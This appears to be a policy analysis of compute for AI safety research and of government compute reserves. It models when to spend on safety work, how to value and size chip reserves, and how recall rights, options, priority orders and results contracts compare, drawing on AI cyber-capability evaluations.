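Slowing AI development is useful mainly if someone uses the extra time, for example to study how to keep AI systems under control. That research also needs compute, and the terms of access can matter more than the stated amount.

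*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because the pledge covered only compute secured to date, the amount would not grow as OpenAI acquired more.

At a fast-growing company, a fixed set of chips gives a safety team far less compute than a fixed share of the total. If the company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the team keeps the same chips, those chips fall from 20% of the total to 8% after one year, 3.2% after two and 0.5% after four. Over the four years, a constant 20% share would supply about ten times as much compute as those chips.

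OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. His remark doesn't show how much of the promised 20% the team received.

Better algorithms would help a team with a fixed stock of compute with only some of its work. If efficiency tripled every year from 2023, the team could repeat an experiment on a 2023 model 81 times as often by 2027. But it could still fall behind if it had to study the company's newest model, which might take far more compute to train and run. A share of the company's total compute suits research on new models better, because the amount grows along with the models.

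### Gan's model of when to spend

Gan models an AI company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, which makes its models stronger, 5% in safety research, which makes them less dangerous, and 45% serving customers, who use them for paid work. The company's total compute doubles every six months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger. The hazard, meaning the chance per month of permanently losing control over AI, is

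hazard = (h + k · speed) · e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from a model of a given capability being in use, k is the danger from each step up in capability, and speed is how fast capability is rising. A month of safety work at the 5% share adds about 0.086 to S, which lowers the hazard by about 8% in every later month.

Using compute early can be better than holding it back because knowledge gained in the first month helps protect against danger throughout the period, whereas by the last month almost all of that danger has passed. Taking compute from customers also sacrifices less at the start, when there is less compute and the models are weaker.

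The numbers depend on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut that chance to 40%. Both percentages are judgments from the scenario, not estimates from data.

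Gan then lets the company move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months.

| How the company spends on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| A share that falls over as many as twelve stages | 51.0% |

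The last three policies cost customers the same, so better timing alone lowers the risk by up to 6.7 percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the twelve-stage policy lowers it to about 14%.

"Early" here means most of the period. The company in the third row cuts its safety share when capability is 30% of the way to the endpoint. Progress accelerates so sharply in the model that Gan's equations put that point at about month 12 of 18. The result therefore supports spending heavily on safety for the first year, then cutting back just before the most dangerous months.

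The model can also be used to evaluate a pace-control reserve, because it lets the company take compute from capability research instead of from customers. Halving the research share delays the endpoint by only about four months, since the company's total compute keeps growing. At the 14.8% safety share, moving a little more compute into safety reduces the hazard by 25% more if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because knowledge then has longer to build up before each new capability arrives.

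That advantage depends on productive safety research. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research reduces the hazard by less than taking compute from customers does, because the company spends longer with dangerous models and learns little in the extra time.

### The case for waiting

If researchers will soon be able to do much more with each chip, a funder might do better to save its money, or credits it can spend on newer machines later. This reasoning doesn't justify leaving chips idle, because lost computing time can't be recovered.

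Gan's model allows for late spending if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough. The best ratio of safety compute to customer compute rises over time only if that productivity grows faster than the sum of three rates: how fast additional chips raise the value of customers' compute, how fast better models raise it, and how fast the remaining danger shrinks. In the scenario, the first rate is 5.5% a month, and adding the average effect of better models brings the total to about 12% a month. Safety research productivity would therefore have to more than quadruple each year, even before adding the third rate.

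A threefold yearly gain in algorithms falls short of that, even if safety research benefits in full. But one of Gan's assumptions makes early spending look better: safety knowledge depends on the share of the company's compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. A team with a fixed number of chips therefore learns less each month as the company's total compute grows. Gan notes that this growth would have no net effect if the part of safety research that uses compute benefited from the growing total, with square-root returns. The ratio would still fall over time for the other two reasons.

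An outside funder with a fixed grant faces a different choice because it has no customers to serve. Suppose algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.4x, so the same money buys 4.2 times as much research after a year. With square-root returns, this yields about twice as much knowledge. Waiting a year is therefore better if at least half of the danger still lies ahead at that point. In Gan's scenario, more than three quarters of the danger remains at month 12, so the funder should wait.

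This calculation is crude and fragile. It assumes that results take effect at once, but a company may need months to build a new safety method into its models. It also assumes that the funder knows when the danger will come. If the whole transition took 12 months instead of 18, the grant would arrive too late to help.

The saving also depends on what the researchers want to study. Waiting makes sense for a large batch of experiments on a fixed set of models, since the cost of each experiment should fall. A delayed grant might buy fewer experiments on the newest models, because the cost of running the leading system has been rising at least as fast as efficiency. Work that trains people or builds tools gains even less from waiting, because cheaper compute doesn't make people learn faster.

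## Calculating the value of a reserve

The outside funder in the last example should wait partly because researchers will have better algorithms a year later. A government buying chips for an emergency can't use that argument, since the chips it buys today can run next year's algorithms too. When it should buy, and how much, depends on what the reserve is worth in dollars. Five inputs are enough for a rough valuation:

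- q, the yearly probability of an emergency
- R, the work the emergency requires before its deadline
- D, the loss that finishing this work in time would avoid
- M, the work that chips obtainable on the open market could do by the deadline
- H, the yearly cost of holding the reserve, minus any income from its normal use

If the reserve itself can do an amount of work W by the deadline, its value per year is

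V = q·D·[s(W + M) − s(M)] − H

where s(x) is the share of the loss that x units of work avoid. The shape of s depends on whether unfinished work is useful. Suppose the open market can supply 40% of the required work. A reserve that does another 50% avoids half of the loss if every part of the work counts. It achieves nothing if only the complete job counts, while one that does 60% is then worth as much as one that could do the whole job. A coverage ratio of 0.6 can therefore be enough, provided the market really delivers the rest.

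The probability q is the hardest input to estimate, because a single pandemic isn't enough to calculate a rate from. But the holder may not need a precise figure. If a reserve costs $9 million a year and would turn certain failure into certain success, avoiding a loss of $1 billion, it pays for itself when q is above 0.9%, or about one emergency in 110 years. If the reserve can serve several kinds of emergency, the holder can add up q·D for each of them, as long as they don't happen at the same time.

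### Buying now or later

Let p be the price of one unit of physical compute, p₀ today and p_t at date t. A government with K dollars can buy K/p₀ units now or K/p_t units later. In an emergency at date t, the early purchase can do A(t)·K/p₀ of work and the late one A(t)·K/p_t, where A(t) is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since today. The late purchase is better by a factor of

(A(t)·K/p_t) / (A(t)·K/p₀) = p₀/p_t

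A(t) cancels, so if old chips can use better algorithms in full, algorithmic progress alone gives no reason to wait, whether the rate is 3x or 60x a year. The safety funder's case was different because its researchers would have used up the early compute immediately, with the old algorithms.

Cheaper hardware does give a reason to wait. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar spent has risen by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%). It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision doesn't count as an improvement. At 49% a year, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much performance after three years.

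Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips came to dominate sales. Waiting for the same chip to get cheaper would have saved little, since Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The series ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover the shortage of 2026.

Delaying a $30 million purchase by a year saves about $10 million at Epoch AI's rate, plus a year's holding cost, but leaves the country without a reserve for that year. If the annual chance of an emergency (q) is 5% and the loss from facing it without a reserve (D) is $1 billion, that year has an expected cost of $50 million, so the government should buy now. Each month of delivery time adds about $4 million to the expected cost. A government that waits until the emergency has begun may get its chips after the deadline, too late to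 use them for that job.

Long calculations can justify a delay even without counting the risk of an emergency. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from 1999, worked out when a scientist would finish sooner by going to the beach and buying a faster computer later. If hardware improves by a factor g_h each year, waiting helps only with jobs that would take longer than

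1 / ln g_h

years on today's machine. They assumed that speed doubles every 18 months, which gives 26 months. With Epoch AI's 49% a year, the limit is 30 months. Emergency jobs last days or weeks, so they fall far short of it.

The limit drops to about eight months if algorithms also improve 3x a year and the job has to keep the methods it started with, as a training run often does. In that case, better algorithms are a reason to delay the job, but still not the chip purchase.

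The cancellation is exact only if old chips get the whole gain. With a usable share u, chips bought now gain A(t)^u instead of A(t), and the advantage of the late purchase becomes

(p₀/p_t)·A(t)^(1−u)

The table shows this advantage if algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware improves at Epoch AI's rate.

| Years of waiting | Old chips get the whole gain (u = 1) | u = 0.65 | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
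| 1 | 1.5x | 2.2x | 3.2x |
| 2 | 2.2x | 4.8x | 10x |
| 3 | 3.3x | 10x | 33x |

The last column is close to a worst case, because the estimate of 0.3 came from one model on two chips, but it still shows that the usable share can matter more than the price of hardware. An agency that tests new models on its old chips every year will learn which column applies to it.

### How many chips to buy

Algorithmic progress affects the size of a reserve much more than it affects the date of purchase. For example, suppose a fixed job needs 100,000 chip-months today, meaning 100,000 chips for one month. The table shows how many chips of the same type could finish that job in a month three years from now.

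| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed if they get the whole gain | Chips needed if u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 6,400 | 43,800 |
| 3x | 3,700 | 37,200 |
| 6x | 460 | 19,900 |
| 16x | 24 | 8,200 |

If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, an agency that bought enough chips for today's requirement would have 27 times too many after three years. An agency that had planned on 16x a year would have less than 1% of the chips it needed. An agency that plans to buy answers from AI models instead of chips could cut its budget faster, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell about 5x to 10x a year.

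The agency has to choose the reserve's size without knowing the rate. It should add chips as long as they cost less than q·D multiplied by the increase in the probability that the reserve is large enough. Suppose the agency assigns probabilities of 20% to 16x, 50% to 3x and 30% to 1.5x (invented for this example), and that holding a chip costs $13,000 a year. If the whole gain is available on its chips, it would need 24 chips at 16x, about 3,700 at 3x or about 29,600 at 1.5x.

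Going from 24 chips to 3,700 costs $48 million a year and raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%, which is worthwhile if q·D is above $96 million. Going from 3,700 to 29,600 costs another $337 million a year and raises the chance to 100%, which is worthwhile only if q·D is above $1.1 billion. An agency with a q·D of $200 million should therefore buy 3,700 chips and accept a 30% chance that they will be too few.

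An agency with more at stake, such as a q·D of $1.5 billion, would want to be covered in the slow case as well, but it shouldn't necessarily order everything now. At $40,000 a chip, 29,600 chips cost about $1.19 billion. The agency could instead buy 3,700 for $148 million, spend two years watching how fast efficiency improves, and order the other 25,900 only if progress is slow. At Epoch AI's rate, the second order would cost $467 million. There is a 30% chance the agency would need it, so the expected total is $288 million.

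About four-fifths of the saving is the option value of delay, which comes from learning how many chips the job needs before buying the second batch. The rest comes from cheaper hardware. Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress is a reason to postpone part of a large order, although the expected rate is no reason to postpone spending a fixed budget. In this example, the delay saves money unless chip prices more than triple, because the agency has only a 30% chance of needing the second batch.

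A shortage is the bigger danger, because the agency may then be unable to buy the second batch at any price. If the chance of this is one in four, the expected loss is about $110 million a year once the chips are due. The saving is also smaller if the agency could rent out or resell chips it didn't need.

The advice to start small can be wrong when the task is competitive. If the rival gets the same algorithms and its hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, a defender who needs 3,700 chips today will need the equivalent of 57,900 in three years. Hardware prices fall too slowly to offset this, so the cost of keeping level rises about 1.7-fold each year. The defender is then certain to need the second batch, so waiting for more information has little value.

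The attacker also chooses when to strike, so q may rise during any gap between orders. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI models can reliably complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. Two models released in spring 2026 exceeded that trend. At the 4.7-month rate, if a government took a year to install the chips it ordered, models would by then be able to complete tasks about six times as long. Work done early can also keep its value, because a flaw that defenders repair this year stays repaired.

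### How much compute a cyber emergency needs

For most emergencies, nobody has measured how much compute a response would need. The best evidence is for cyber defence, because AISI has tested how much better AI models perform when they can use more tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports tests in which models attempted hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens each. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and at the same rate, reaching 50% would take about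 650 million tokens.

Logarithmic returns have an odd consequence for the size of a reserve. Let n be the number of chips, b the gain in success per doubling and h the yearly cost of holding one chip. If success is a constant plus b·log₂(A·n), one more chip adds b/(n·ln 2), whatever the value of A. The best size is the one at which the last chip just pays for itself:

n = q·D·b / (h·ln 2)

If q·D is $50 million, h is $13,000 and b is 5.4 points, the best number of chips is about 300. Better algorithms raise the chance of success but don't change this number until that chance nears its maximum.

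In practice the best number may rise, because b seems to be growing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones. At the frontier, a model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could complete tasks that take an expert roughly 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, it could complete tasks of roughly 14 hours at the same rate. AISI also found that the tokens a task requires grow almost in proportion to the time it takes a person. An hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions, so planners can crudely estimate R from human working time.

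*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) provides the underlying comparisons. All ten models tested on the cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on four of them they also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. The fixed-job table may therefore be too optimistic for difficult cyber work, where much of the progress comes from solving tasks that earlier models couldn't, rather than from using fewer tokens on old ones.

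By contrast, on HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. A reserve used to answer doctors' questions in an epidemic would need chips in proportion to the number of questions, and extra computation on each answer would be mostly wasted.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, is a useful starting point for estimating the size of a national cyber effort. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each, and was still making progress at that limit. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The network had no active defenders, so a real attacker might need more tokens.

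A government that wanted to test 10,000 organisations in the same way, ten times each, would need to process 10 trillion tokens. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200s, about 1,800 chips could do this in 30 days, and renting them would cost roughly $10 million at November 2026 prices. DeepSeek's model may find fewer flaws per token than Mythos, and the estimate leaves out the people needed to repair them.

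*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) puts the cost of one Mythos attempt at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. At that price, the same programme would cost $1.25 billion. AISI's earlier runs used up to 50 million tokens and never cost more than $60. At $60 per 50 million tokens, the programme would cost about $12 million. Those runs used older and perhaps cheaper models, but $1.25 billion still looks like far too high an estimate for anyone who can run a comparable model on their own chips.

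The article's main argument is that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. This is the purest example of the competitive task. The argument is fairly convincing for searching code, but it applies less well once an intruder is inside a network and the defenders have to work out what happened.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared AI models' performance on offensive hacking challenges and on investigations of recorded attacks. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of the hacking challenges with a limit of $0.80 per challenge and 86% with $2.10. On the investigations, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8, the best investigator, scored 93.9% and used search tools and other software 603 times, compared with 4,450 times for DeepSeek at the $2.10 limit. Extra budget often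 went on more searches after the model had missed the important clue.

The investigation test has only 31 questions from an old public data set, and some models earned about half the points without looking at the evidence, presumably because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points from spending beyond $0.80, so more compute can help investigators, but the results suggest that access to a better model would help them more than a larger stock of chips would.

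Large reserves do have an advantage because they can divide their tokens among many independent attempts at a task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but beyond some point starting a new, independent attempt gained more than continuing the old one. Independent attempts can run on different chips at the same time, so a reserve with a one-week deadline can use thousands of chips, whereas a single long attempt would leave most of them idle.

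### Three reserves compared

The health ministry from the earlier examples can hold idle chips, rent its chips out with a recall right, or buy a capacity option. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The job | 1,000 H100s for 20 days; an unfinished job is worth nothing |
| Yearly probability of an emergency | 5% |
| Loss avoided | $1 billion |
| Open market during the emergency | 300 H100s |
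| Size of the reserve | 700 H100s |
| Purchase | $40,000 per chip including its share of the server, repaid over five years at 5% interest, no resale value |
| Power and space | 1.3 kW per chip, $1,800 a year per kW, electricity at 8 cents per kWh |
| Staff, repairs and test runs | $1,400 per chip per year |
| Income with a recall right | $2.11 an hour for 60% of the year, minus $1,000 a year for sales and support |
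| Capacity option | $2,000 per chip per year, plus $3.92 an hour if used |
| Chance that the capacity works in time | Idle 95%, recall right 90%, option 80% |

The purchase price agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $39,000 for 1.3 kW. The rents come from Sarı, whose November 2026 median for an H100 on demand is $3.92. Customers who accept interruptions pay about 46% less, or $2.11. Both are list prices, and negotiated prices may be lower. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings. That suggests a tight market but doesn't show how many chips the ministry would get, so the figure of 300 is a guess.

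The option fee and the chances of success are also guesses. Idle chips can be used without waiting for anyone to stop using them, but they may have hidden faults. When chips are recalled from other users, those users may delay giving them up. The option has the lowest estimated chance of success because cloud providers favoured their largest customers in the 2026 shortage.

An idle chip costs about $13,000 a year, or $9.1 million for all 700. Leaving it switched off saves little, because running costs are modest next to the cost of building and equipping a data centre, as *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports from an analysis by Bernstein, an investment research firm. A rented chip costs $14,900 and earns $11,100, so the recall design costs a net $2.7 million. The option costs $1.5 million, including the expected rent. The table gives the yearly value of each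 design in millions of dollars. (It leaves out the rent for the 300 open-market chips, which is the same for all three.)

| Case | Idle chips | Recall right | Capacity option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions as above | 38.4 | 42.3 | 38.5 |
| Option works 90% of the time | 38.4 | 42.3 | 43.5 |
| Loss avoided is $100 million | −4.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Loss avoided is $10 billion | 466 | 447 | 399 |
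| Open market supplies nothing | −9.1 | −2.7 | −1.5 |

The recall right ranks first on the original assumptions, and would until its rental income fell by about half. The ranking is much more sensitive to the chance that the option delivers. If that chance rises from 80% to 88%, the option ranks first, and nobody has the records needed to distinguish 80% from 88%. If the loss exceeds about $2.6 billion, idle chips are worth more than the recall right, because their five-point advantage in reliability is worth more than all the rent.

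The supply of chips on the open market doesn't change which of the three designs is the best buy, but if no chips are available there, all three are useless, because the ministry can't finish the job with only 700. Enlarging the recall reserve to 1,000 chips costs about $1.1 million more a year. This is worthwhile if the chance of finding no chips on the market is above about 2.5%, as seems likely after the shortage of 2026.

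A cash-settled futures contract wouldn't solve this problem, because it would compensate the ministry for higher rents but wouldn't give it any chips. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, announced contracts on H100 and B200 rents for launch on 5 October 2026, each covering a month's rent. They pay out in cash according to a price index, as TechRound's *Compute costs are now as tradeable as oil futures* explains. The ministry might be unable to rent chips even with that money, since SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out across all GPU types in early 2026.

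Algorithmic progress can also change the ranking when the comparison covers all five years over which the ministry pays for its chips. The job is fixed, so it needs fewer chips each year. Eventually the 300 on the open market can do all of it, and the reserve adds nothing for this job from then on. If the option contract runs from year to year, its holder can then stop paying the fee, but an owner still has to pay for the chips. The next table shows undiscounted five-year totals in millions of dollars.

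| Efficiency gain on H100s | Years until 300 chips are enough | Idle chips | Recall right | Capacity option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 192 | 212 | 193 |
| 1.4x a year (u = 0.3) | 3.7 | 128 | 151 | 141 |
| 3x a year (u = 1) | 1.1 | 7 | 36 | 42 |

The option becomes a better choice than the recall right if efficiency on H100s improves by more than about 1.8x a year. An owner could reduce the loss by selling the chips early, and the recall design would pay for itself if tenants used the chips for 81% of the year instead of 60%. In either case the ministry would have less reason to prefer the option.

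The first row of that table also describes a requirement that grows exactly as fast as efficiency. If the requirement grew faster, as it can in a competitive task, the reserve and the open market together would soon be too small to meet it under all three designs.

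## Reserve designs that adjust to efficiency gains

Every design in the health ministry's comparison fixed the number of chips at the start, and only the yearly option contract let the ministry stop paying once it needed fewer. A government can also write rules that shrink the reserve when better algorithms make some chips unnecessary, or enlarge it when a rival pulls ahead. Most of these rules have precedents in reserves of medicines, aircraft and oil, and several of those precedents failed in ways a compute reserve could easily repeat.

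### Staggered replacement

A holder with enough money for one full set of chips every five years can spend it all at once or replace a fifth of the chips each year. The table compares chips bought all at once with the new chips the same money would buy in each year, using Epoch AI's estimate that hardware performance per dollar rises 49% a year. The last column also assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that old chips get only part of the gain (a usable share, u, of 0.3).

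| Year after purchase | Old chips get the whole gain | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 31% |
| 3 | 45% | 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 1% |

A reserve that replaces a fifth of its chips each year stays at 53% in the first case and 29% in the second. These are also the five-year averages for the single purchase, so staggering the purchases adds no capacity. It does avoid the years when capacity would be below average, which matters a lot to a holder who can't choose when the emergency comes.

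At u = 0.3, the newest fifth of the chips does about 69% of the reserve's work. The operator should therefore run the current best model on the new chips and move the old ones to lighter jobs, such as sorting hospital records with a small model. Older chips with strong double-precision performance could instead run hurricane or weapons simulations, where they may outperform the chips that replaced them.

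The closest precedent is the Strategic National Stockpile, the US reserve of medicines and medical equipment, which NITRD names as the inspiration for its computing pilot. Some manufacturers hold the stockpile's drugs and sell older packs to ordinary customers before they expire, replacing them with fresh ones. The government also tests some nearly expired drugs and keeps those that still work. A compute reserve can use both practices, but an old chip has fewer suitable uses each year, whereas a hospital can use a nearly expired pill exactly like a new one.

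Stock rotation works only with continued funding. The US Strategic National Stockpile distributed tens of millions of N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government still hadn't fully replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. A compute reserve has the same weakness, because skipping one year's purchase does no visible harm that year.

Staggering purchases also divides the reserve into batches of different ages. Five batches of 200 chips can answer doctors' questions about as well as 1,000 identical chips can, because each question runs separately. But a training run that needs 1,000 closely linked chips may be impossible, or may run at the speed of the oldest batch. If a rival's hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, a holder with a constant budget still falls behind, however evenly it spreads its spending.

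### Recall rights

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet has the most developed system of recall rights. Its main incentive, according to FreightWaves' *Defense Department conscripts 6 airlines for Afghanistan evacuation*, is that only member airlines can bid for the Pentagon's peacetime airlift contracts. Members must commit at least 30% of their suitable passenger aircraft. According to Air Mobility Command, which manages military airlift, the airlines continue to operate the aircraft themselves and must have them and their crews ready 24 to 72 hours after receiving a task, depending on the stage of activation.

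The Civil Reserve Air Fleet's three stages let the military take a few aircraft for a small crisis without disrupting the whole industry. The Pentagon activated the first stage on 22 August 2021 to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan, and flights began the next day (Janes, *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions*). It covered 18 aircraft, or 4% of the 450 enrolled that month according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. This was only the third activation in 70 years, so there is evidence that a small recall can be fast but little evidence about a large one.

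The most useful feature for a compute reserve is that airlines commit a share of their fleet. Suppose a cloud provider's fleet is equivalent to 100,000 of today's chips and grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years, a right to 1% of the fleet would cover the equivalent of 15,600 of today's chips, much of it in new hardware, while a right to 1,000 named chips would still cover only those chips. The government would benefit from better algorithms under either contract, but only the share would let it keep up with a rival whose hardware grew at the same pace.

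The incentive may be weaker for cloud providers than for airlines. A provider could give up federal contracts with little effect on its business when a single AI company spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute. The federal blueprint offers 20% additional capacity to publicly funded computing centres, while the National Science and Technology Council suggests exploring reimbursement for commercial clouds. Reimbursement would cost more if better algorithms raised chip rents.

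A further obstacle for military users is that classified work can't currently run in commercial data centres, partly because foreign nationals may work there. In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip* (2026), an article from The Hill republished by QOSHE, Space Force Major Katherine Carroll proposes a reserve of commercial AI data centres, similar to the military's reserve of commercial aircraft. She argues that a large stockpile at classified sites would sit idle between crises and might still be too small in a war with China. She wants software controls to replace physical separation in defined emergencies. She accepts that such controls can fail, but thinks the risk may be worth taking if the military could then retrain an important model in days instead of weeks.

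A less risky arrangement would use commercial chips for the government's unclassified work, which could free its secure machines for secret work. Airlines played a similar role in the 2021 Kabul evacuation, carrying people onward from safer places while military aircraft made the dangerous flights into and out of the city. The arrangement would free only the secure capacity now used for unclassified work, which might not be much.

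### Options and reservations

A reservation commits the buyer to pay for certain chips on certain dates, whether or not it uses them. A capacity option costs less because the buyer pays the full rent for the chips only if it uses them. Reservations suit hurricane season, which comes every year, while options suit an epidemic that may not come for decades.

How useful either contract remains as algorithms improve depends on its wording. A ten-year option on 1,000 H100s would entitle the holder to chips that may not run the models of 2036. The holder could instead ask for the provider's newest generation, or for any chips that pass a current test, and revise the quantity every year. For a fixed job that needs 1,000 chips now, an efficiency gain of 3x a year would reduce the order to 333 chips at the first revision and 111 at the second.

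Electricity grid operators have long used this kind of contract, paying power stations to be available. During a cold spell in December 2022, nearly a quarter of the generating capacity in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, was out of service. PJM imposed large financial penalties on the owners, but these did not replace the missing electricity. The share out of service was close to the 20% failure rate that the earlier valuation assumed for a compute option, though one cold spell on a power grid is weak evidence about cloud contracts.

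Buying from several providers makes a reserve more reliable if they fail for separate reasons. Suppose three providers each hold half the required capacity and each delivers in 80% of emergencies. At least two would deliver in about 90% of emergencies, which is enough to meet the full requirement, but fees would be 50% higher than with a single provider. The gain disappears if all three favour the same large customers in a shortage. A provider might also sell the same standby capacity to two governments, so the contract should identify the racks and allow unannounced tests. Without tests, a buyer could pay for years before discovering in an emergency that the chips were already in use.

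### Priority orders

A government can also order chips only when it needs them and have its orders filled first. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can give an order a priority rating, and the supplier must generally fill it before unrated orders. The Act treats emergency preparedness as part of national defence, so the government could use it for an epidemic as well as a war.

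In April 2020 the US health department used the Defense Production Act to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors for delivery by the end of August. Nearly five months was fast for a carmaker that had to learn to build ventilators, but it would be too slow for a ministry with 20 days to screen drugs. An order for chips already made, or for cloud capacity already running, could be filled much faster.

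Priority orders adapt well to better algorithms because the government decides what to buy only when it needs it. By then, a fixed job may need so few chips that a supplier can easily divert them. For a competitive task, the government would get the newest chips but might need so many that other users, such as hospitals or the developer of the model the government wanted to run, would lose theirs.

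A priority rating changes who gets chips but doesn't increase the supply. CNAS (2026), a US defence think tank, expects chip production to limit the growth of AI compute for at least another year, since new factories take years to build. A US order can put the government first in line at Nvidia, but it can't directly bind a Taiwanese factory. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. In the National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling for a New Strategy to Improve U.S. Access*, an adviser recommends that the Pentagon work with chip designers early enough to be ahead of other buyers when new chips appear, which would make a priority rating less necessary.

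### Prepared sites

A holder can build a site with power, cooling and security, then wait to buy the chips. Using the earlier figures, space and power capacity for 1,000 H100s cost about $2.3 million a year, compared with $13 million with the chips included. By waiting, the holder avoids having to guess which generation of chips it will need or how many. If algorithms improve quickly and a fixed job needs far fewer chips, the holder can rent out the spare space, which should hold its value better than an old chip.

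The site still has to suit chips that don't exist yet. A building designed only for air cooling can't support Rubin chips, so it makes sense to install liquid-cooling pipes and high-capacity power feeds at the start, even if the first chips don't need them.

The US government tried something similar with vaccines. From 2012 the health department paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep manufacturing capacity ready in Baltimore. When the company began producing COVID-19 vaccines there, it contaminated and ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Keeping a building on standby doesn't give it a practised workforce, so a prepared computing site should run at least a small cluster all the time. Its staff would then know the cooling system and the security rules before the other chips arrive.

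The chips for a prepared site may also fail to arrive. According to CNAS, power was the most common constraint on AI growth in 2024 and 2025, but the tightest constraint in 2026 is shifting to chip production. A prepared site would have been most valuable in 2024 and 2025, when others had chips but nowhere to power them. In 2026, it needs to be paired with an option to buy chips or a priority order for them.

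### Contracts for results

All of these designs require the government to work out how many chips it needs. It could instead pay a provider to be ready to deliver a result, such as screening 50 million compounds to a stated accuracy within 20 days of a request. The provider would choose the chips and algorithms. Governments have bought vaccines this way. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, with payment due only after regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it.

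The fee determines who gains when algorithms improve. Suppose the provider has to set aside 1,000 chips in the first year, at a cost of $2,000 each, and can return chips to other customers as it needs fewer. The table covers a three-year contract in which nobody calls for the work. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Fixed fee of $2 million a year | Fee that falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays in total | $6.0 million | $3.9 million |
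| Provider's profit if efficiency rises 3x a year | $3.1 million | $1.0 million |
| Provider's profit if efficiency rises 1.4x a year | $1.6 million | −$0.5 million |

With a fixed fee, the provider keeps the whole gain, which gives it a strong reason to adopt better methods. With a falling fee, the government gets part of the gain in advance and the provider takes the risk that progress will be slow, so the provider would probably ask for a higher starting fee. A contract for 1,000 chips at the same $6 million would give the government the gain as extra capacity. By the third year the chips could do the job nine times over, but a ministry that needs to do it only once would have no use for the rest.

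They could also set the fee each year by testing how many chips the job takes. This would protect both sides from a bad forecast, but the provider would lose revenue every time it found a method that needed fewer chips, so it might stop looking for such methods.

A provider paid by the result has an incentive to lower quality, since a smaller model or a coarser number format would save it money on every compound it screens. The government can check for this by hiding compounds with known answers among the real ones. Suppose the contract allows errors on 2% of compounds, and the government hides 500 known ones and rejects the batch if it finds more than 16 errors. A provider that kept to the 2% limit would fail less than 3% of the time, while one whose cheaper model made errors on 5% of compounds would be caught about 96% of the time. The hidden compounds have to resemble the real ones, or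 the provider could recognise them and screen them more carefully.

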